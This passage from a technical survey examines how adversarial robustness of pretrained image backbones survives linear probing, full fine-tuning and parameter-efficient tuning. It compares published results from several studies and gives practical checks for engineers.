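The batch-normalisation statistics that Salman and colleagues left updating during linear probing can also affect robustness. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each signal h using a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and two learned weights, γ and β:

$$h'=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

In training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of them for later use. At the common setting of 0.1, each batch replaces a tenth of that average. After 50 batches, the ImageNet statistics make up only 0.5% of it.

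Recomputing batch normalization statistics on the new images can change a model's robustness. The layer divides each signal h by its standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned scale γ, so a perturbation that shifts h by Δ shifts the output by γΔ/σ. If a signal varies half as much on the new images as on ImageNet, σ halves and the same perturbation shifts the output twice as far. The new final layer then receives different features from those the original robust backbone produced, and these may be more or less stable than the originals.

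Liu and colleagues tested their fine-tuning method with and without an extra pass over the new images that updated only the statistics. Across five datasets, the extra pass changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.3 points. They trained all the weights after this pass, so the effect on a linear probe could be different.

Keeping a backbone fully fixed requires freezing its weights and putting its batch-normalisation layers in evaluation mode. The whole model should also be in evaluation mode during the attack, because otherwise the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch.

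### Attacking before or after enlargement

For the same ℓ∞ budget, an attack on an enlarged image is at least as strong as one on the original, and it can use much finer patterns. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack on the enlarged image is often weaker. Enlarging an image increases a perturbation's ℓ2 norm, so applying the same ε after enlargement may restrict the attacker far more.

Liu and colleagues make resizing part of the model, so their attack acts on the original image. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge CIFAR images to 224 × 224 but don't say clearly whether they attack the original or the enlarged images, which makes their robust accuracies hard to compare with those from other papers.

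It is easy to attack the wrong version of an image by accident. Salman and colleagues' image-loading code resizes and crops images before they reach the network, so a standard PGD attack added after that step will perturb the resized image. Testing against tampering with the original files requires moving the resizing into the model so that gradients can pass through it.

### Blur and noise are a separate test

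Robustness to common corruptions means staying accurate on images with blur, sensor noise, fog and similar damage. This damage does not depend on the model, whereas an adversarial perturbation is the most harmful one an attacker can find for a particular model.

For a linear score, w·x, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the score by ε‖w‖. Random noise of the same length typically shifts it by only ε‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the attacker's shift is about 388 times as large. Real networks are not linear, but the same effect helps to explain why a model can withstand visible noise and still fail under a perturbation too faint to see.

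A model that resists adversarial attacks may still do poorly on corrupted images, because visible noise can have an ℓ2 norm more than ten times an attack budget of 3. Utrera and colleagues found that robust backbones did better on blurred Caltech-101 photographs. That result is therefore evidence about accuracy on degraded images, and the same models could rank differently under an adversarial attack.

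## How much robustness survives when only a linear layer is trained

A linear probe on a robust backbone can resist attacks even though its final layer was trained without adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues showed this in 2019 with probes on a robust ImageNet ResNet-50. The table compares their CIFAR probes with the source model and with the same architecture trained adversarially from scratch on each CIFAR dataset, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255.

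| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio (robust divided by clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model on ImageNet | 59.05% | about 27% | 46% |
| Linear probe on CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26% |
| Linear probe on CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 22% |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | not reported | 53.11% | – |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-100 | not reported | 29.54% | – |

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 probe keeps most of the source model's 27% robust accuracy, but the two models' robust accuracies are not directly comparable because choosing among ten classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. The loss is larger when robust accuracy is measured as a share of clean accuracy. Under attack, the source model still correctly classifies 46% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with only 26% for the CIFAR-10 probe.

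Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself gives more than twice the probe's robust accuracy, but it takes far more computation and, according to Shafahi and colleagues, gives considerably lower clean accuracy. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, where labels are scarce, the probe had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning of the same backbone. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than the probe, but the probe stayed more accurate on clean images.

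### What a new task costs

Training the last layer on unmodified images does little by itself to reduce robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layers of robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks on such images from the same dataset, robust accuracy did not fall. The losses in transfer must therefore come mainly from the change of task.

To isolate the effect of new classes, they split CIFAR-100 at random into two halves of 50 classes and trained a robust backbone on one half. A probe for the same 50 classes had 64.96% clean accuracy and 25.16% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. A probe for the other 50 had 58.48% clean and 15.86% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was about nine points lower on the new classes even though all the images came from the same dataset, but part of that gap could be because the second half happens to be harder.

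The two probes average 20.51% robust accuracy, which Shafahi and colleagues compare with 22.76% for a network trained adversarially on all of CIFAR-100. The comparison favors the probes, because each probe has 50 possible classes and the network has 100.

Accuracy falls further when the probe and backbone are trained on different datasets. A probe for CIFAR-10 on a robust CIFAR-100 backbone had 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A probe for CIFAR-100 on a robust CIFAR-10 backbone had 41.59% and 11.63%. Probes on standard backbones had 0.00% robust accuracy in all these tests.

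### The adversarial sensitivity score

Laura Nern and colleagues, in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, explain these losses by how far an attacker can move the backbone's features. Let g(x) be the features of image x, and let W be the final layer, with one row of weights Wᵢ for each class. The score for class i is then Wᵢ · g(x). The adversarial sensitivity score is the average, over n images, of the largest shift in the features that a perturbation within the budget can cause:

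$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

Computing it takes images from the new task but no labels and no final layer. The score limits how much an attack can raise the loss of any linear probe on those images:

1. Suppose an attack shifts the features by Δ. The score for class i changes by Wᵢ · Δ, which is at most ‖Wᵢ‖ times ‖Δ‖ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.
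2. The cross-entropy loss rises by at most twice the largest change in any class score. The worst case is that the correct class's score falls by that amount while a rival's rises by the same amount.
3. Replacing each shift with the largest one possible and averaging over the images gives the bound.

$$L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;2\,\max_i\|W_i\|_2\; S$$

The bound holds for any backbone, regardless of how it was trained. A second version also covers unseen images from the same source by adding a sampling error proportional to 1/√n.

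### A condition for one image

Nern and colleagues also prove a condition under which an attack cannot change the prediction for a particular image. Let y be the predicted class and j a rival. A feature shift Δ changes the gap between their scores by (W_y − W_j) · Δ, so the prediction is safe if, for every rival j,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

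where f(x)ᵢ is the score for class i. The right-hand side is the distance from the image's features to the boundary between the two classes.

In an invented example, a probe scores a photograph 5.0 for "glacier" and 3.0 for "mountain", and the weight vectors of the two classes are 1.6 apart. The score gap is 2.0, so the tolerated feature shift is 2.0 / 1.6 = 1.25. If no perturbation within the budget can move the features by more than 0.9, no attack within that budget can turn "glacier" into "mountain". A perturbation that moves them by 1.5 may still leave the prediction unchanged, because the shift may point away from the boundary.

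The class with the second-highest score does not always set the limit. If "sea" scores 2.6 and its weights are a distance of 3.0 from those of "glacier", the tolerated shift is only 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. The attacker then needs a smaller shift to reach "sea" than to reach "mountain".

### Six transfers

Nern and colleagues trained linear probes on two robust backbones, a WideResNet-50-2 pretrained on ImageNet and a WideResNet-34-10 pretrained on CIFAR-100. They attacked both with 20-step PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, using a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone but only 1/255 for the ImageNet one, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The last column gives the share of test images that meet the condition for a safe prediction.

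| Pretraining and downstream task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Intel Image (scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
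| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |

The first backbone has a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet. The score roughly doubles on Intel Image, where the probe stays robust. It is 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker can make the probe mislabel every image by changing each colour value by a single step out of 255. Clean accuracy does not predict this loss of robustness, since the CIFAR-10 probe is slightly more accurate than the Intel Image one.

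The score is less useful for small differences. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, it is twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the Fashion-MNIST probe's robust accuracy is 14 points higher.

In a milder test, Nern and colleagues kept the classes fixed but added zoom blur to the CIFAR-100 images, then trained new probes on the CIFAR-100 backbone. At the strongest blur they used, the sensitivity score rose from 0.835 to 1.195 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. Random noise had a similar but smaller effect.

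### Two conflicting results on CIFAR-10

For transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, Nern and colleagues found 16% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, while Shafahi and colleagues found 22.66% at 5/255. A larger budget should lower robust accuracy, so the two experiments must also differ in some other way.

Image size could explain much of it. Nern and colleagues normally enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 256 × 256, and when they enlarged them less, robustness changed sharply.

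| Enlarged to | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% | 66% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% | 75% |

Enlarging the images to 128 pixels instead of 256 lowers clean accuracy by six points and more than triples robust accuracy. Their appendix implies that the attack acts on the enlarged image, in which case an attacker at 128 × 128 can change only a quarter as many values as one at 256 × 256. If Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 32 × 32 originals, which is unclear, their attacker was far more restricted than the budget of 5/255 suggests. The backbones also differ, and neither study isolates the cause.

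In the resizing test, the score falls by only a fifth between the first two rows, so anyone using it to choose an image size would miss most of the improvement.

### How loose the bounds are

For the Intel Image probe on the ImageNet backbone, the largest weight norm is 1.4, so the bound allows an attack to raise the loss by up to 2 × 1.4 × 2.75 = 7.7. The measured rise is 0.14, 55 times smaller. The bound is too loose to rule out complete failure, since guessing evenly among the six scene classes gives a loss of only about 1.8.

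The condition for single images is also strict. Every image that met it withstood the attack, but so did many images that didn't meet it. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, 18% to 46% of the images that withstood the attack met the condition, depending on the task. With the ImageNet backbone on CIFAR-10, less than 1% did.

Both results assume that the largest feature shift points in the direction most harmful to the final layer, but it usually does not. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence from large pretrained vision transformers in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They used PGD to turn an image's features as far as possible from their original direction, without using the downstream task. The resulting images disrupted both classification and segmentation, but an attack designed for one task did more damage to that task.

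PGD can miss the largest shift, so checking the condition with PGD gives only an estimate. For classifiers on frozen encoders, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) guarantees a radius within which no perturbation can change the predicted class. This guarantee applies to a modified encoder with smoothed features, so it does not cover a plain linear probe.

### Smaller weights in the final layer

The weight norm in the bound suggests penalising large weights when training the probe. Nern and colleagues tried this with an ℓ2 penalty of strength 0.01.

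| Pretraining and downstream task | Largest weight norm: no penalty | Largest weight norm: penalty | Rise in loss under attack: no penalty | Rise in loss under attack: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.14 | 3.57 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 2.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
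| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The loss rises less under attack in five of the six cases. Nern and colleagues take this as support for regularising the probe, but they report no accuracies for these models. A smaller rise in loss need not mean more robust predictions. Halving every weight halves all the class scores, which usually shrinks the rise in loss but doesn't change any predicted label, with or without an attack. In the condition for single images, halving the weights halves both the score gap and the distance between the weight vectors, so the tolerated shift stays the same.

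A penalty can improve robust accuracy only if it also changes the directions of the weight vectors. Trying a penalty takes little compute, but it is worth keeping only if it improves robust accuracy on validation images.

### Other bounds

*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) gives another bound that needs no labels from the new task. This bound applies to backbones whose features are random draws from a distribution that depends on the image. It limits the adversarial loss by how much an attack changes that distribution, and the paper suggests minimising this change during pretraining.

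Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, replace the sensitivity score with a contrastive loss, L_con. This loss is low when an attacked image's features point in nearly the same direction as those of the original and away from those of other images:

$$L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}}\;\le\; M_C\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-L_{\text{con}}\big)}$$

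M_C limits how fast the final layer's loss can change as the features move, M is the number of comparison images, and τ is a constant chosen for the contrastive loss. As in the bound by Nern and colleagues, one factor describes the final layer and the other describes the stability of the features. Unlike the sensitivity score, the contrastive loss also depends on how far apart different images are. A shift of a given size should do less damage when the images are well separated. Liu, Huang and colleagues use the result to design a network that processes images before they reach a standard backbone, so whether the result predicts transfer better than the sensitivity score remains untested.

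*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) shows that, in a simplified network, a final layer trained on clean data inherits robustness if adversarial pretraining has purified the features so that each hidden unit responds to a single pattern. Pretraining on clean images can reach the lowest possible clean loss and still leave the downstream model vulnerable.

A transformer can also adapt without training a new layer, by taking labelled examples in its input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that adversarial pretraining can make such a model robust on new tasks when all the examples are clean, whereas standard pretraining cannot, even with unlimited data. Robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction.

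### Probes on vision transformers

Vision transformers show the same dependence on the task. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Andong Hua and colleagues trained standard linear probes on two robust transformers pretrained on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, then attacked the probes with ten-step PGD at 8/255, twice the pretraining budget.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | Caltech-256: clean | Caltech-256: robust |
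|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.57% | 19.87% | 82.85% | 32.72% |
| Swin-B | 90.33% | 21.91% | 85.01% | 47.10% |

Both backbones keep more robustness on Caltech-256, whose photographs of objects resemble ImageNet, than on the tiny CIFAR-10 images. The convolutional networks show the same pattern. On Caltech-256, Swin-B leads the other backbone by 2 points in clean accuracy and 14 in robust accuracy.

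Hua and colleagues did not compute sensitivity scores, so these results don't show how well the score works for transformers. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) later ran a comparison with adversarially trained probes, and the top eight entries all had robust backbones. A robust DeiT-S, a fairly small transformer, came first, and the best robust ResNet-50 came fifth.

### Using the score before choosing a backbone

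An engineer with a few hundred unlabelled images can compute the sensitivity score before paying for labels:

1. Prepare the images exactly as the finished system will, including any enlargement, and set ε to the budget that the system must withstand.
2. Run PGD on each image to maximise the distance between its original and perturbed features. Start from a random perturbation, because the gradient of the squared distance is zero at the original image.
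3. Do the same for a sample of ImageNet images with the same backbone and budget, and divide the new task's score by the ImageNet score.
4. If the ratio is near 1 or 2, label some images, train a probe and attack it. If it is 10 or more, expect the probe to lose most of its robustness, and try a smaller enlargement or another backbone first.

These thresholds are rough because they rest on three transfers from one ImageNet backbone at a budget of 1/255. Step 3 needs the division because raw scores depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the score ten times as large. Comparing raw scores between backbones can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

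The sensitivity score can't predict clean accuracy or distinguish between two tasks that use the same images. Nern and colleagues trained a small standard network on drawings of simple shapes, then used its features to predict each shape's size, orientation and position. The score was 23.80 for all three tasks, but the rise in loss under attack, adjusted for the size of the final layer's weights, ranged from 1.20 for predicting orientation to 3.32 for predicting size.

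The score also gives little information about robustness when training updates the backbone, because the features then change. Nern and colleagues found that full fine-tuning kept more robustness than the linear probe did on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where the ImageNet backbone had its highest scores.

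## What full fine-tuning on ordinary images does to robustness

Full fine-tuning on unmodified images usually gives higher clean accuracy than a linear probe, but it can remove nearly all of a backbone's robustness. In one experiment, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42% with a linear probe and 4% after full fine-tuning. With a different backbone and a smaller attack budget, full fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy than the probe, 38% compared with 16%.

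### Why robustness can disappear

Adversarial pretraining keeps features stable because its loss includes perturbed images. The standard fine-tuning loss depends only on the features of unmodified images. Two backbones that give the same features for those images have the same loss, even if a tiny perturbation changes one backbone's features drastically and the other's barely. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy stability without raising the loss.

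Fine-tuning can also lower the loss by using fragile features that help to predict the new labels. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, describe this with a simple model. Each image has a label y of −1 or +1 and d weak features, which are random numbers with mean ηy and variance 1. A classifier that averages the features and takes the sign of the result has an accuracy of

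$$\Phi\big(\eta\sqrt{d}\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.0233. A single feature then predicts the label 51% of the time, but the average predicts it 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.0466 against the label reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 1%.

Li and colleagues also use the model to argue that updating more weights makes a classifier more vulnerable, but their derivation wrongly treats the features whose weights change as extra, independent features. When all d weights change, their update doubles every weight, which leaves every prediction the same. The model explains why fragile features help reduce a standard loss, but not why full fine-tuning should hurt robustness more than a partial update.

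### Retraining from the last block backwards

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues tested how much of a robust network they could retrain before it lost its robustness. They started with robust WideResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which had 45.84% and 22.76% accuracy against 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. They gave the last of the 17 blocks new random weights and trained only that block for 20,000 steps on unmodified images from the same dataset. They then did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on.

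Retraining the final layer and the batch-normalisation block before it slightly raised robust accuracy. As more blocks were retrained, robust accuracy suddenly dropped. Retraining all 17 blocks amounts to standard training from scratch, which gave 0.00% robust accuracy on both datasets.

The drop may be sudden because each retrained block can amplify the shifts it receives from the block before. If each one doubled the size of a shift, four blocks would multiply it by 16 and eight by 256. Robust early blocks could not prevent this, because the amplification happens after them. Shafahi and colleagues did not measure the shifts, so this explanation remains a guess.

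Another experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that starting from the pretrained weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does, need not preserve more robustness than starting from random ones. They transferred a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, training only the final layer for the first half of the run and then all the weights except the batch-normalisation parameters. Their loss included a penalty for changing the features, but its lowest setting, 10⁻⁷, was too small to have much effect. At that setting, clean accuracy was 89.07% and robust accuracy 0.61%, compared with 72.05% and 17.70% for a frozen backbone.

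Robustness may also depend on a small share of the weights. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially fine-tuned a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, then zeroed the 5% of weights with the largest accumulated gradients under attack. Robust accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, but only to 39.48% when they zeroed a random 5% instead.

However, zeroing the high-gradient weights also lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter for ordinary classification too. Zeroing a weight usually changes it much more than fine-tuning does. The result makes a rapid loss of robustness plausible, but does not show that standard fine-tuning damages these weights.

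### Linear probing compared with full fine-tuning

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* compares linear probing, full fine-tuning, and a two-stage method that trains a linear probe and then updates all the weights. Training the probe first gives the final layer sensible weights before its gradients change the backbone. All three methods train on unmodified images. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one.

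| Pretraining and downstream task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
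| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

Linear probing gives the highest robust accuracy on every task with the CIFAR-100 backbone but the lowest on every task with the ImageNet backbone. With the ImageNet backbone, however, the three methods are nearly equal on Intel Image.

Training a probe before full fine-tuning does not reliably protect robustness. Compared with full fine-tuning alone, it raises robust accuracy by 20 points when the CIFAR-100 backbone is transferred to Intel Image, but lowers it by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Fashion-MNIST. It also updates the backbone for half as many epochs, so its gains could come from training the backbone for less time.

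### Why the order reverses

The difference in attack budget alone could cause the reversal. When the CIFAR-100 backbone is transferred to CIFAR-10, the fully fine-tuned model is 23 points more accurate than the probe with no attack, but 38 points less accurate at 8/255. The two must be equally accurate at some budget in between. If that budget is above 1/255, which is the budget used for the ImageNet backbone, full fine-tuning would also be more accurate than the probe for the CIFAR-100 backbone at 1/255. Nern and colleagues do not report results for the CIFAR-100 backbone at that budget.

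The effect of full fine-tuning also seems to depend on how much the new task differs from the pretraining data. Among the three ImageNet transfers, which share a backbone and a budget, full fine-tuning adds 0.5 points of robust accuracy on Intel Image, 22.6 on CIFAR-10 and 63.5 on Fashion-MNIST. The backbone's sensitivity scores before transfer follow the same order. When the features are already unstable on the new images, there is little robustness for a probe to preserve, and fine-tuning can add more. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule.

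Image size may explain part of the mismatch. With CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 128 × 128, the ImageNet probe reaches 57% robust accuracy, higher than either form of fine-tuning at 256 × 256. Nern and colleagues do not report fine-tuning at 128 × 128, and the attacker is also more limited at that size. Still, the probe's poor result at 256 × 256 is not a fair measure of the best a frozen backbone can do.

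Higher clean accuracy explains very little of the change in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet backbone, full fine-tuning raises the ratio of robust to clean accuracy from 17% to 39%. If the ratio had stayed the same, robust accuracy would have risen by only about one point. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, clean accuracy rises by 23 points while the ratio falls from 60% to 4%.

The amount of training is also an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10, the ImageNet backbone received about 15,600 updates during full fine-tuning, twice as many as the CIFAR-100 backbone, with the same initial learning rate of 0.001. But the ImageNet backbone was fine-tuned with smaller batches, so the two runs are not equivalent.

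The data cannot isolate the effect of the source model because the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet backbones differ in size (46 million and 66 million weights), architecture, pretraining data, pretraining recipe, image size and attack budget. Attacking every model at both 1/255 and 8/255 would separate the effect of the attack budget from that of the other differences without any new training.

The losses at 8/255 are easier to interpret than the gains at 1/255. When two research groups transferred robust CIFAR-100 networks to CIFAR-10 by updating all the weights on unmodified images, robust accuracy fell below 4%. Anyone expecting attacks of that size should assume that standard full fine-tuning will remove the protection unless a test shows otherwise.

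### Image corruptions and learning rates

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022), Yamada and Otani found a similar loss of robustness, but to common corruptions rather than attacks. They used two ResNet-50s whose ImageNet training included artificially altered images, one trained with DeepAug+AugMix and the other with ANT. On ImageNet, both withstood blur, noise, weather effects and digital damage better than a standard ResNet-50. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the standard network lost a smaller share of its accuracy than either of them across the 15 types of corruption.

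Their explanation is that gradient updates can erase robust features learned in pretraining. The result fits that idea, but it doesn't directly measure how much robust accuracy survives fine-tuning. Neither network was pretrained on PGD-style perturbations computed for each image, as robust backbones are, and neither was tested under adversarial attack on CIFAR-10.

A smaller learning rate should change the pretrained features less. In their supplement, Yamada and Otani tested this on a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME, another set of artificial image changes. They fine-tuned it to label every pixel in ADE20K scenes and to detect objects in COCO photographs. The table shows the share of performance each model lost on corrupted images.

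| Task | Largest learning rate | Middle learning rate | Smallest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K segmentation | 29.7% (0.01) | 30.8% (0.005) | 26.1% (0.0025) |
| COCO detection | 22.3% (0.04) | 22.0% (0.02) | 21.8% (0.01) |

The smallest rate preserved the largest share of performance on both tasks, but the difference on COCO was only half a point, and on ADE20K the middle rate did worse than the largest. Smaller rates also lowered performance on clean images and, on COCO, on corrupted images too. The COCO model that preserved the largest share of its performance was therefore not the best one on corrupted images.

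All the runs had the same computing budget, so the models with smaller learning rates may not have had enough time to learn the task. A low learning rate is worth trying for robustness to attacks, but these results do not show that it will work.

### Robustness during training

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues started with ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned it on unmodified images from five datasets and measured its robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning, using 15-step PGD attacks at ℓ∞ 1/255.

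On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The early rise is expected because the model starts with an untrained final layer and must learn the classes before it can classify them under attack. The later fall suggests that continued training makes the model rely more on fragile features.

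Li and colleagues report this rise and fall in robustness for all seven fine-tuning methods they tried, including linear probing. Linear probing does not change the backbone's features, so its decline in robustness must come from how the final layer uses them.

Their results show that a standard backbone can finish with about 10% robust accuracy at 1/255, so some of the 38.4% that Nern and colleagues measured when transferring from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 may not come from adversarial pretraining. Fine-tuning and attacking a standard WideResNet-50-2 in the same way would show how much of it does.

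### Adapters, LoRA and other partial updates

Several methods make fine-tuning less demanding by training only a small number of weights. BitFit updates the bias terms, which are constants added inside each layer. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and learns a compact correction to each. Adapters are small new layers inserted into the network, and Compacter is a version with fewer weights. (IA)³ learns multipliers for the signals inside the network.

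Li and colleagues compared these methods by the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy each reached at any point in training. The table gives the area under the curve formed by those combinations, and a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Downstream task | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | LoRA | Adapter | Compacter | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
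| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CUB200 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit does best on the two CIFAR datasets, and Compacter does best on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that methods that change the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different parts of an image, work better on harder tasks. The table only weakly supports this, because BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three harder datasets, and full fine-tuning beats both LoRA and Adapter on Caltech-256.

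Their text also puts Compacter 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the table gives 24%. The 57.5% figure matches Stanford Dogs.

These rankings may not apply to robust backbones. Linear probing comes last on three of the five datasets here, but it was tested on standard backbones, whose frozen features were already fragile. Freezing a robust backbone can preserve much more robustness, as the probes on the CIFAR-100 backbone show. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained models to future work, so it is still unclear whether a robust backbone would keep its protection when tuned with LoRA or BitFit on unmodified images.

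Visual prompting leaves the network unchanged. It learns a pattern to add to every input image and assigns some of the original ImageNet classes to the new labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, trained such patterns on ordinary images for three robust ImageNet models and one standard model. On flowers, house numbers and textures, the robust models kept some robustness, while the standard model had none. The robust models also had lower clean accuracy than the standard model.

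That experiment used only FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, so robust accuracy could be much lower under PGD or AutoAttack. The most robust source model did not always give the best result on the new task.

### Signs of loss to monitor

Clean validation accuracy gives no warning, because it can keep rising while robustness disappears. An engineer who fine-tunes a robust backbone on unmodified images can check for losses during training:

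1. Train the final layer first, then record clean and robust accuracy before updating the backbone. Without this baseline, the normal improvement of a new final layer can hide damage to the features.
2. Attack the same validation images at regular intervals, with the norm and budget that the finished system must withstand. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested every 50 steps up to step 700, every 1,000 up to step 3,000, and every 6,000 after that. With batches of 128, running ten-step PGD on 200 images every 50 steps adds roughly a third to the computation. A change of a few points on so few images may be chance.
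3. Watch for robust accuracy falling while clean accuracy rises or stays level. A fall in the ratio of robust to clean accuracy can reveal a problem earlier, while both accuracies are still rising.
4. Track the difference between the loss on attacked and unmodified images. For the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, Nern and colleagues measured 0.73 with a linear probe and 8.7 after full fine-tuning. Growing confidence can also widen this gap, so a sudden increase is a reason to check robust accuracy, not proof of a loss.
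5. Save the model at every test, and choose the one with the highest robust accuracy among those that meet the clean accuracy requirement. Run AutoAttack on that model before relying on it.

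## Preserving robustness without attacking the new task's images

Standard fine-tuning can remove a backbone's robustness, and adversarial fine-tuning, which methods such as TWINS and AutoLoRa refine, takes a lot of computation. Methods that need less computation train on unmodified downstream images and get their robustness from a network that has already been trained adversarially.

### Learning without forgetting

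Li and Hoiem designed learning without forgetting to teach a network a new task without losing an old one. Shafahi and colleagues adapted it in 2019 to keep the features of a robust backbone during full fine-tuning:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L\big(z(x,\theta),\,y,\,w\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\big\|z(x,\theta)-z_0(x)\big\|_2$$

Here z(x, θ) is the list of features that reaches the final layer, z₀(x) is the same list from the robust backbone before fine-tuning, and w is the final layer's weights. A larger λ holds the new features closer to the old ones. The original method compared the networks' outputs, but Shafahi and colleagues compared features because their earlier experiments had traced robustness to the backbone. Training takes three steps:

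1. Run every downstream training image through the robust backbone once and store its features.
2. As a warm start, train only the new final layer for 10,000 iterations, with 128 images in each.
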